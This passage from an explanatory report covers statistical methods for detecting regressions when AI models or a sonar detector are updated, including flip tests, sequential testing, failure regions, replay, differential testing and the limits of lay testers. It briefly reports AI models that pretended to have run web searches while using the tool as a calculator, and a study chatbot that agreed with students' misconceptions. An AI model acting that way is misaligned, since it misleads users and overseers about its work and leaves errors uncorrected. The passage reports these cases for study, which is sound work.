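Across all the questions combined, the smallest drop the team detected was 0.29 percentage points. It came from storing part of the largest model's working memory less precisely, which produced 453 negative and 395 positive flips (p = 0.025). Another compression of the same model lost 0.20 points, with 346 negative and 306 positive flips, but this drop was not significant (p = 0.063). The smallest detectable overall drop in tests of this size is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3 points, at least for models with flip rates of 3% to 4%. The operators' 200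 passes are much less sensitive. With 20 flips, the smallest significant drop is 5 points, from 15 negative flips and five positive ones.

The team combined the six sets in three ways:

- The *pooled test* adds up the flips from all the sets and treats them as one large set. It works best when the damage is spread evenly.
- The *max-drop test* looks at the set with the strongest evidence of a drop. Picking the worst of six is unfair to the model, so a computer simulates fair coin tosses for all the flips many times and counts how often the worst simulated set looks at least as bad.
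- *Fisher's method* calculates a p-value for each set and combines them, by adding up their logarithms and multiplying by −2. It is usually a compromise between the other two.

The team flags a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. In theory this could raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, but the rate stayed lower in simulations.

The pooled and max-drop tests gave different results for one compressed model. It lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. On a set of difficult science questions, though, it had 17 negative flips and four positive ones. The max-drop p-value was 0.014, low enough to flag the model under the team's rule. The drop could still be due to chance, since the team tested about a dozen compressed models.

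The operators could treat each type of seabed as a separate set. Suppose nine of their 14 negative flips were on sand, with no positive flips there, and the other 11 flips were split almost evenly. The pooled p-value is still 0.058, and Fisher's method gives 0.076. The max-drop test gives 0.002, which is strong evidence that the new version is worse on sand. But the operators must choose the groups before they see the flips, because with enough ways to divide 200 passes, some division will contain a group that looks much worse by chance.

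Kübler and colleagues also point out that cases on which the versions always agree cost money and add nothing to the test. To find such cases, they ran an original model ten times on 12,032 questions, with a little randomness in its answers. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. Dropping those would have removed nearly half the questions but only 356 of the 2,472 flips caused by one compression. A developer who tests dozens of versions should probably drop them. Doing so is riskier for a receiving unit, because the dropped questions include the easiest ones, where users have stopped checking the answers and a new failure would do the most harm.

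### When the same input gives different answers

The sonar detector gives the same output each time it processes the same recording, but most chatbots have some randomness in their answers. If an office asks each version every question only once, some of the flips it counts will be caused by this randomness rather than by the update.

Turning the randomness off doesn't remove all of these flips. Kübler and colleagues ran one of their original models twice with the same command and the randomness off. The second run got 163 questions wrong that the first had got right, and 168 right that the first had got wrong. All but three of these 331 flips were on mathematics problems. They happen because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware or on which other requests the machine is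 handling. Changing only the hardware or the serving software produced flips on 2.4% to 2.8% of questions.

This kind of noise goes in both directions about equally, so it seldom looks like a drop. But it makes the total number of flips a poor way to detect one. One compressed model had flips on 8.7% of questions, but 1,095 were negative and 1,106 positive, so it was no less accurate than the original. Another had flips on 9.0%, with 1,241 negative and 1,042 positive, and was clearly worse.

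An office can measure its own noise by asking the old version every test question twice, with the settings that staff actually use, and counting how often one answer is right and the other wrong. It then does the same with the new version. The average of the two rates is roughly the share of questions that would flip between the versions through noise alone. If this rate is 5% for each version, and 11% of questions flip between the old version and the new one, noise accounts for about 5 of the 11 points and differences between the versions account for the other 6. Mistakes by the people who score the answers also add flips.

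### Repeated runs or new cases

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise, but does nothing about the luck of which questions are in the test. With R runs of each version per question, the 5% noise shrinks to 5% / R and the other 6% stays. The office would then need these numbers to detect a 5-point drop with 80% power:

| Runs of each version per question | Questions needed | Total runs of each version |
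|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 3 | 190 | 570 |
| 5 | 170 | 850 |

New questions are therefore a better use of runs than repeats. With 1,350 runs of each version, the smallest drop the office could detect is 2.2 points if it asks 1,350 different questions once each, and 4 points if it asks 270 questions five times each. Repeats make sense when running the model costs almost nothing and new questions are expensive, for example because a lawyer has to write the correct answer to each one.

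Counting repeats as new cases overstates the evidence for a drop. If the six operators replayed their 200 recordings five times, they would get 70 negative flips and 30 positive ones. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.00004, although they had learned nothing since the first replay. Kübler and colleagues propose first averaging each version's results on each question. A computer then randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" on each question, thousands of times, and counts how often the swapped data show a drop at least as large as the observed one. The team used this method on a model that had answered every question 24 times. A second round with the same model scored 0.47 points higher, and the test correctly found no evidence of a difference.

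Repeated runs can also show which individual answers have changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology, where therapists use a "reliable change index" to judge whether a patient has improved by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. The index for a question is

(share correct with the new version − share correct with the old version) / standard error of the difference

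and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change. Cacioli asked two pairs of model versions 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. On this index, 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse.

Cacioli then compared the index with single answers given with randomness off. Of the 329 questions that flipped in the single runs, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. He estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability.

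The index probably counts too many changes as reliable. It uses one standard error for every question in a pair of versions, but Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 questions either always right or always wrong. Those questions have hardly any noise, so the shared standard error is too small for the others. For the Llama pair, two more correct answers in ten are enough to count as reliable change. On a question that both versions answer correctly half the time, luck alone would produce a difference that large about half the time. Some of the 179 "missed" changes were therefore probably noise. The estimate of three runs has the same weakness, and an office would need many more to tell whether one particular answer has become worse. It can find out whether the update is worse on average without determining whether any individual answer has changed.

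### Adding trials after an unclear result

With a p-value of 0.058, the operators will be tempted to plant another 50 objects and test again. In an ordinary test, the 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance and the results are tested once. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn against adding trials after an unclear result in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, which is about robotics, where comparisons often use 10 to 60 trials and a person has to reset the scene after each one.

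Each extra check during a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If two equally good versions go through 200 passes, the running difference between them drifts up and down by chance, and it may cross the alarm line after 80 passes and come back by 200. An operator who checks after every 40 passes and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for one who checks only at the end.

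A sequential test lets evaluators check the results several times during a trial, but it requires stronger evidence at each look than a test with only one look would. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method from clinical trials in which the evaluator fixes the number of looks beforehand and applies the same threshold at each. The p-value has to fall below about 0.03 if two looks are planned, and below about 0.017 if five are. In the paper's test on records of 206 models that interpret images, evaluators who needed a model's score only to within 2.5 points could stop after a fifth of the questions. That saving is for scoring a single model, and comparing two similar versions usually takes more questions.

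### A running score for the sonar detector

*A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), written for the test director's office, traces the theory of sequential testing to a US Navy captain in the Second World War who wanted a rule for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early. The statistician Abraham Wald worked one out in 1943, and it was useful enough that the government kept it secret for a time.

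The operators could apply Wald's rule with a pocket calculator. They start with a score of 1 and change it only when a case flips. Under the 8% and 3% pattern, a flip is negative with probability 8/11, compared with 1/2 if the versions are equally good. They therefore multiply the score by (8/11) / (1/2), or about 1.45, for each negative flip, and by (3/11) / (1/2), or about 0.55, for each positive one. They keep testing until the score either reaches 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, in which case they report a regression, or falls to 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, in which case they report no drop of that size.

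The test would end if the first eight flips were all negative or the first three were all positive. On average the operators would need roughly 160 passes if the drop were real and 105 if the versions were equally good, compared with 270 for the fixed test. With 14 negative flips and six positive ones the score is 5.0, so they would need more passes unless the score had already crossed a limit. The test still has a 20% chance of missing a real 5-point drop by stopping at the lower limit. A commander who finds that risk too high can lower the limit, but the test would then take longer.

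The score can also be read as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that each flip will be negative. If negative and positive flips are equally likely, the bets are fair, because 1.45 and 0.55 average to 1, and the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. Operators who wait for a score of 20 instead of 16 can therefore check after every pass and stop at any point, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

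*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) builds on this idea to decide whether an update has improved a model, made it worse or changed its accuracy by a negligible amount. A change counts as negligible only if there is separate evidence against a drop and against a gain larger than the tolerance, so a lack of evidence never counts as a pass. A second language model predicts which answers are correct, and the method uses these predictions to choose which questions a person should score next. Nobody has to score a question when both versions give the same final answer, which could save an office a great deal of reading. In tests on question-answering data, the method needed fewer human scores than the alternatives.

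Other recent methods make early stopping easier to adopt. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) shows how to convert any fixed-size test into one that can be stopped early. At each step, the tester calculates the probability that the full test would report a difference if the remaining data came from equally good versions, and stops once that probability is high enough. Snyder and colleagues designed a test for experiments with few physical trials. It needs up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

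Defence testers seldom use sequential tests, according to Wojton and colleagues. Test plans usually fix the number of runs and the budget long in advance. Scoring a run can also take longer than the gap before the next one, and the parties may disagree about the score. One exception is McGinnity (2014), which described a sequential solution for the operational test of a mine neutralisation system.

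The six operators would gain little from stopping early when replaying recordings, because all 200 might take only an afternoon. Sequential testing is more useful when each case needs a planted object, a boat or an expert's judgement. It also requires a random order, because if the first 60 recordings all come from calm sand, stopping there leaves rock untested. Even in random order, stopping after 60 passes leaves at least 12 of the 72 combinations of conditions untested.

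## Looking for failures confined to a few conditions

An update can ruin a detector in a small part of its operating conditions while leaving it as good as before almost everywhere else. Testers call that part a failure region, and describe it as sparse when it is small. Suppose the retrained sonar detector now misses every half-buried object that a drone records at low sonar gain, and that such passes make up 1% of the unit's work. The overall detection rate falls by less than a percentage point, far too small a drop to detect with 200 passes. The operators will catch the failure only if at least one pass falls in the region and somebody notices the miss.

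If each of 200 random passes has a 1% chance of showing a failure, the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. More generally, if a set of conditions makes up a share s of all passes and the detector fails under those conditions with probability q, the chance that n random passes show no failure from them is (1 − sq)ⁿ.

| Region's share of passes | Failure rate inside it | Chance that 200 passes show no failure from it | Passes needed for a 95% chance of one failure |
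|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 13% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 37% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 90% | 5,990 |

The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. Suppose an office asks a new chatbot 200 typical questions and finds no invented regulations in the answers. A chatbot that invents one in 1.5% of answers would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the office can rule out only rates above roughly 1.5%. When a test finds no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If staff ask 10,000 such questions a week, a 1.5% rate would still mean about 150 answers with invented regulations.

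### Touching a region and recognising it

The six operators can improve on random passes by spreading their 200 recordings evenly over all 72 combinations of conditions, so that 56 combinations get three passes each and 16 get two. With 200 random passes, about four combinations would get none.

But the old detector missed one object in ten, and nobody called it broken. If a healthy 90% detector spreads its misses evenly, the number of combinations with at least one miss will be about

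56 × (1 − 0.9³) + 16 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 15.2 + 3.0 ≈ 18

So if the new version can no longer find distant cylinders on sand in rough water, the operators will see misses in that combination and in about 18 others. The failed combination stands out somewhat because all three of its passes are misses, but a healthy detector also produces at least one all-miss combination by chance in about one test in five. If detection in the bad combination has fallen to 50%, its three passes will include two or more misses only half the time, and one or two healthy combinations will probably have two or more misses too.

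Sorting the negative flips by combination works better than sorting the misses, because the flips exclude objects that the old version also missed. If a harmless update flips 4% of passes from right to wrong at random, the chance that every pass in at least one combination flips is only about 3%. Real flips probably cluster more than this, so a combination in which every pass has flipped is a reason to look again but doesn't prove a fault.

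Retesting requires new recordings, because replaying the old ones will give the same answers. The designer could hold ten reserve passes for each combination and print a rule on the test card telling operators to play the ten reserves if every pass in a combination flips, and to report four or more misses. A detector still working at 90% would miss that many about 1% of the time, and one that has dropped to 50% would do so about 83% of the time. Operators don't need statistics to apply the rule, but somebody has to plant and log 720 reserve passes, or go out again to record more after the first result.

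This helps only when the failure region matches a named combination. The low-gain fault's region doesn't, so the 200 passes are no better evidence against that fault than 200 passes on random tests.

### Older limits on testing for rare failure

Butler and Finelli worked through this arithmetic decades ago in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a typical requirement for critical equipment, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

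The two NASA engineers also considered whether testers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Slow systems were an exception. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million years drop to 1.3. They warned, though, that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

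Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software researchers in London, reached much the same conclusion in a 1993 paper. Others have often cited it for a hard limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reply that they never set one, and that the limit depends on how much failure-free testing someone can do. By 2011, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts had moved to the simulation itself and the program that marks the answers.

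Self-driving cars brought the problem to a wider public. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in the previous six years. But Kalra wrote in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that "widespread deployment will be the true test", and pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks.

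That is roughly what happened. Google's project became Waymo, which had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by its March 2026 update, according to EVwire. Waymo now adds over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would drive 275 million in about 16 months. But the evidence came from cars already carrying passengers, and there is much less of it for any single city or condition. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. For crashes that set off an airbag, which are more common, the same miles were enough to show a statistically significant drop.

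A unit whose detector changes every week can't build up evidence this way, because most of its hours were logged on earlier versions. It doesn't have to prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but it does need a better way to choose cases than drawing them at random.

### Replaying past failures and past work

Cases that went wrong before are the obvious ones to keep. Each time a crew reports a miss, somebody saves the recording, and every later version has to process it. This takes little effort and catches old faults that return.

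A library of past failures is a poor way to find new ones. If the operators replay the 20 objects that the old version missed, the new version can only match or beat the old one, so the test cannot produce a negative flip. The library can reveal regressions only on cases that an earlier version missed and the current version now handles.

Such a library can be a poor predictor of a new model's behaviour. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write that reply instead. Among kinds of misbehaviour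 whose frequency changed by at least half, the first method predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, which is about chance, and the second did so 92% of the time.

Replaying ordinary work also means that nobody has to guess where the new version will fail. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used a web-browsing tool as a calculator while acting as though they had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught this before release.

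Their forecasts of how often it would happen were much worse. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. The operators face the same risk if they replay recordings on a desktop computer that doesn't match the one on the drone. Overall, the forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, mainly because many of the rates hardly changed.

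Replay covers more cases but can still miss failures in rarely sampled conditions. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a million replayed conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

An office could replay last month's questions with fairly simple software, if privacy rules allow it to keep them. Marking the answers is harder. OpenAI used another language model with a written instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and specialists had to check that it marked accurately. An office without its own logs could use public ones. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

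### Where the old and new versions disagree

Planting objects to provide ground truth is expensive, but a unit that routinely searches the seabed already has plenty of recordings without ground truth. Differential testing uses these recordings by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking only at the cases where their answers differ.

Suppose the unit has stored 10,000 sonar pictures of shapes that might be mines, with no record of what most of them were. The operators run both versions overnight, and the versions disagree on 300 pictures. Each shape either is or isn't a mine, so the operators know before looking at those pictures that one version is wrong about each. They can then examine 300 pictures instead of 10,000 to decide which version made the mistake. They still need a correct answer for those 300, and a few may need a diver.

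The improvement for sparse regions is large. If the new version always fails in a region that makes up 0.1% of the shapes, and the old version succeeded there, about ten of the 300 pictures will come from that region. The chance that the log contains none is roughly 1 in 22,000, compared with 82% for 200 random passes. Ten similar pictures in a pile of 300 are much easier to recognise than one miss among many. An operator who sees that they are all dark and show half-buried objects has found the region, even if nobody had named gain as a factor.

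When the versions agree, testers can't tell whether both are right or both wrong. In the first comparison of the 200 passes, both versions missed the same eight objects, and differential testing would have skipped all of them. Such shared errors are probably common. Butler and Finelli criticised the assumption that separately written versions of an aircraft program fail independently, and they argued that experiments with several versions supported their criticism. A retrained detector has far more in common with its predecessor than programs by separate teams have with each other, because it starts from its predecessor's weights and most of the same training data.

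The disagreements between the two versions include every negative flip in the log, since a negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The errors that stay hidden are those both versions make, which the unit already faced before the update. These shared errors become dangerous when conditions change, for instance when an enemy lays a new type of mine that neither version recognises.

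If the drones store only the shapes that the old version flagged, the log will contain few objects that the old version missed, and the new version will get too little credit for finding them. The log will also lack any conditions that the unit hasn't met yet.

Chatbots are harder to compare because two replies can be worded differently and both be correct. An office can compare final answers, such as a date or a sum, or use another language model to check whether the replies agree in substance. Some disagreements will be random noise, as with flips.

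### Covering more conditions with altered recordings

Combinatorial coverage, of which pairwise designs are the simplest kind, guarantees that tests include every chosen combination of named conditions. This works when the list of conditions is short. If the operators added five more factors with three levels each, such as gain, burial depth and marine life, the 72 combinations would become 17,496, and 200 passes could cover about 1% of them. A pairwise design would still need few tests, but would probably miss a failure that occurs only when four conditions are combined.

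Some researchers have instead tried to measure test coverage inside the network, by counting how many of its artificial neurons the tests activate. Wiesbrock says such measures can hint at systematic errors but don't establish whether the system is good enough for its job. These measures also require access to the model's internals, which a receiving unit may not have.

A cheaper extension is to alter recordings whose answers are already known. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) advises US defence evaluators to test models on slightly corrupted inputs and on data that differ from what the designer assumed. The operators could make four altered copies of each of their 200 recordings: one darker, one brighter, one with added noise and one shifted sideways. The copies show the same objects, so they provide 800 more cases with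 known answers without a boat trip. If the new version fails on 40 of the darkened pictures and the old one on five, the operators have found the low-gain fault.

The alterations have to be realistic. Darkening a picture only approximates recording it at low gain, which also changes the noise, so a sonar specialist should choose the alterations and their limits. The operators then need only press a button to run the test. As with repeated runs, the 1,000 results don't count as 1,000 independent trials.

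### Guided search in simulation

A computer that can generate and mark test cases can also learn where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Each template produced about 100,000 variants, and they used a formula to calculate the correct answer to each.

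The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, a juggler has some golf balls and a fraction of them are blue. About 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when that fraction was 2/7. It once calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12, when the answer is 24. Testers would probably not have thought to list 2/7 as a test condition.

The search begins with random variants. The computer records which values occur in the failures, draws those values more often in the next batch, and repeats this several times. By then it is sampling mostly from the conditions where failures occur, so the raw failure rate is far higher than the normal rate. The computer corrects for this by weighting each failure by the case's normal probability divided by its probability in the search.

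In a sonar simulation, suppose low-gain pictures make up 1% of normal work but half of the 1,000 cases in the search. Each failure among them gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5, or 1/50. If the detector fails on 200 of those pictures, they add

200 × (1/50) / 1,000 = 0.4%

to the estimated failure rate, which is right for a region that covers 1% of the work and in which the detector fails 40% of the time.

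With this method, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with random sampling to get equally precise estimates. The reduction was smaller where failures were less concentrated, and under fourfold in one case. They could also distinguish models that look identical on ordinary tests, such as two with over 99.9% accuracy on the same template, whose failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%.

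The search's weakness for a receiving unit is that it needs a failure to start from. If a batch contains none, the next batch is just as random. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that had too few failures to study. Six operators can't run 10,000 random cases to look for a first failure the way a computer can.

Another kind of search starts from near-failures. It keeps the worst cases in a batch, for example the worst tenth, makes small variations on them, and repeats the process on the variations. Three rounds of keeping the worst tenth lead to cases that random sampling would produce once in a thousand tries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to find prompts that make chatbots produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method works on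 models behind a vendor's interface, but it requires a measure of how bad each answer is, such as its length. The researchers built their prompts from points in another model's vocabulary, so few resemble anything a clerk would type, and they warn against treating their probability estimates as rates in real use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that requires access to a model's internals. Researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample harmful answers from it, and reweight the results to estimate how often the original would give such answers. They can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

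A simulation is also useful only to the extent that it resembles real conditions. For the sonar detector, somebody would have to generate realistic echoes from half-buried objects, and the detector may fail a simulated test only because the echoes are wrong. The operators should review the worst failures, reject any that could not occur at sea, and try to reproduce the rest with planted objects.

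Companies already use simpler simulations for routine testing. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take less than ten minutes. The tests caught regressions and a server that lacked the software for reading the agent's commands. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. The simulation made up the responses of tools that would change a customer's account, so the tests could not show what happens when an agent really uses them. A batch of 100 also has only a 63% chance of including a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of the total.

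### Forecasting failures from near-failures

A tester who has seen no failures may still have seen some close calls. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used close calls to predict failures that would appear only in larger tests. A chatbot that answers a question safely once may still give a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. The researchers estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each test question, then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they asked more questions.

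They found that −ln p for the worst question tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a bad answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies the same factor again for each further step:

| Number of questions | Worst question's −ln p | Its chance of a bad answer |
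|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions. When they used 900 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. An estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high wastes investigators' time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that accounts for both problems.

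The forecasts have to start from small probabilities. The vendor can often calculate these from the model's output probabilities, but an outsider has to estimate them by asking each question many times, which is expensive. In one experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or at least a million answers in total. They also had to define the bad behaviour in advance. They assumed that people would go on asking the same kinds of questions, so an office that has just started using its chatbot for contracts can't forecast from last month's questions about travel expenses.

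The sonar detector's close calls are the objects that score just above its threshold. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to such scores, which measure how close a model comes to failing each task. It also fine-tunes models to make the forecasts more accurate. The developer would do this fine-tuning, though a receiver could ask for it.

Forecasting from close calls assumes that the worst failures follow the same trend as the close calls. The juggling problem gives reason to doubt this, because the fraction 2/7 caused most of the errors and other fractions rarely caused any. If an update has created an isolated failure region and the test sample contains nothing from it, the sample will have no close calls from that region, and the forecast will be falsely reassuring. The method suits a known danger that gradually becomes more likely with use, but is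 much less suited to finding a regression that nobody has thought of.

### What a field team can run in two days

These methods differ most in how much an expert has to prepare before the update arrives and in what the people who receive it have to do.

| Method | What experts prepare | What the field team does |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past failures and work | Software that stores inputs and reruns them; tested rules for marking open-ended answers | Saves failures and ordinary inputs; starts the run |
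| Old-new disagreement | A viewer that shows the disputed cases without naming the version | Judges each case and groups similar ones |
| Coverage and altered recordings | The design, reserve passes and realistic alterations | Plays the runs and follows the card |
| Guided search | A simulator, a list of what can vary and a program for the weights | Rejects unrealistic cases and tries to reproduce the rest |
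| Forecasting | A definition of failure, access to probabilities or scores, and the fitted curve | Supplies representative inputs |

The six operators would probably learn most from the pictures on which the two versions disagree. They could run the 200 planted passes and the 10,000 stored pictures through both versions on the first night. If two operators independently judge each of the 300 disputed pictures, at a minute per picture, that takes ten hours in total, or an hour and 40 minutes per operator. They could then spend most of the second day planting objects in whatever conditions the disputed pictures have in common.

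## What non-expert testers can and cannot judge

The six operators' plan to examine 300 disputed sonar pictures works only if they usually judge a picture correctly. Exactly one version is wrong about each picture. Suppose the new version is wrong about 180 and the old one about 120, a difference of 60. Operators who judge 80% of the pictures correctly will blame the new version for 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 120 = 168 errors and the old one for 132. They will report a difference of 36 instead of 60, and they won't be able to tell from their results that this is too low.

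When people say that users tested a model, they may mean that the users judged its outputs, used it as they would in ordinary work, noticed that something seemed odd, or worked out from all the scores whether the update was worse. A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

### Operating the model as in ordinary work

Users bring the wording, equipment and habits of the real job to a test without any instruction. *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing* (Chmielewski and Murphy, 2025) describes a six-day US Army test in which soldiers from a brigade's support battalion used an AI assistant to operate and repair power generators and battlefield software. A soldier enters the equipment's stock number and describes the fault, perhaps only as "screen broke". The assistant finds the relevant manual, lists the steps and refers problems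 it can't solve to a human specialist.

Sean Murphy, who develops the assistant and attended the test, said that the soldiers' feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that his team fixed every bug it noticed within 24 hours. The team also added 22 features between testing days, such as displaying images. An event like this can show whether soldiers can use the tool, whether it handles a two-word complaint, and what they find missing. A developer would learn these things much more slowly from a desk.

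The Army's article doesn't report an error rate, how many faults the soldiers entered, or how long the repairs took, although a warrant officer on the project concluded that the tool gets equipment working faster than traditional methods. If a soldier follows the assistant's advice and replaces a working part along with the broken one, the generator starts and the advice looks correct. The event was also a poor way to find regressions, because the team kept changing the assistant. A feature added on the third night could have caused it to get a question wrong that it had answered correctly on the first day, and the soldiers would have found out only by asking that question again. The developer also relayed the soldiers' praise, which is the kind of arrangement that independent test agencies exist to avoid.

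In a survey for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of 51 volunteers had informally tested new models, most often by trying tasks from their own work and comparing the outputs side by side. Only 6% of the volunteers were non-technical, so such testing may be less common among non-technical workers.

### Noticing that something is odd

Side-by-side comparison helps people notice faults. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 university students spent 40 minutes each looking for harmful bias in an image generator, and filed 164 reports. About 74% of the reports compared pictures from different prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" looked fine until seeing them beside the much higher-quality pictures for "Indian people". Professionals who evaluate AI systems found the reports useful.

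The students' search was narrow, however. Of their tags for groups that a picture might harm, 69% were for race or gender. Students who read more of the worked examples found problems at a higher rate, but often submitted close variations on those examples. In an earlier trial, every participant struggled to explain what was harmful about a picture, even after sensing that something was wrong. Similarly, a sonar operator who writes "seems worse on rock" has given the designer a lead, but hasn't established a regression.

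Non-experts can miss a difference between two chatbots even when it affects their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning used two chatbots to fix faulty programs. One chatbot corrected the students' misconceptions and the other agreed with them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% noticed no difference, and on average they rated the two equally helpful and reliable.

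The researchers designed the chatbots to differ only when a student had a misconception, so the agreeable chatbot was worse only when the student was least able to notice. An experienced sonar operator has fewer misconceptions about sonar, but an office worker asking about an unfamiliar branch of law is in much the same position as these students.

### Deciding whether an output is wrong

People who know a business can still miss errors in an AI's work on it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales. They warned the participants each time that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the best three a bonus for finding flaws. The participants didn't consistently catch any of the flaws, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

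Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot some of the flaws. The AI was asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Omissions were harder to spot than mistakes. Most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing staff would normally consider.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94 American adults with two clinically trained raters. Both groups read AI replies to people in distress and looked for several behaviours, including whether the reply endorsed the person's account of who was to blame. The majority vote of about three lay raters found 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that both experts had marked. Where both experts found no endorsement, the lay vote also found none 86% of the time.

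With only 30 instances, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts also agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the question. The lay raters' overall opinions were even less informative. They gave three styles of reply average helpfulness ratings between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4, so a satisfaction survey would have missed that the styles differed in how much they endorsed the writer's view.

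Non-experts' confidence doesn't help to identify which of their judgements are wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that people asked whether a doctor or an AI had written a medical answer were right about half the time, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right. In other experiments, people saw AI answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy. They rated these about as highly as doctors' answers and said they would follow the advice. Newer models make fewer medical errors, but the remaining ones are probably no easier for a patient to recognise.

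Averaging many people's ratings may not help either. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), experts' ratings of a set of summaries differed between the systems that wrote them, while crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarised. If a receiver used ratings like the crowdworkers' to compare two versions of a model, the ratings would mostly reflect the articles rather than differences between the versions.

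### Agreeable answers

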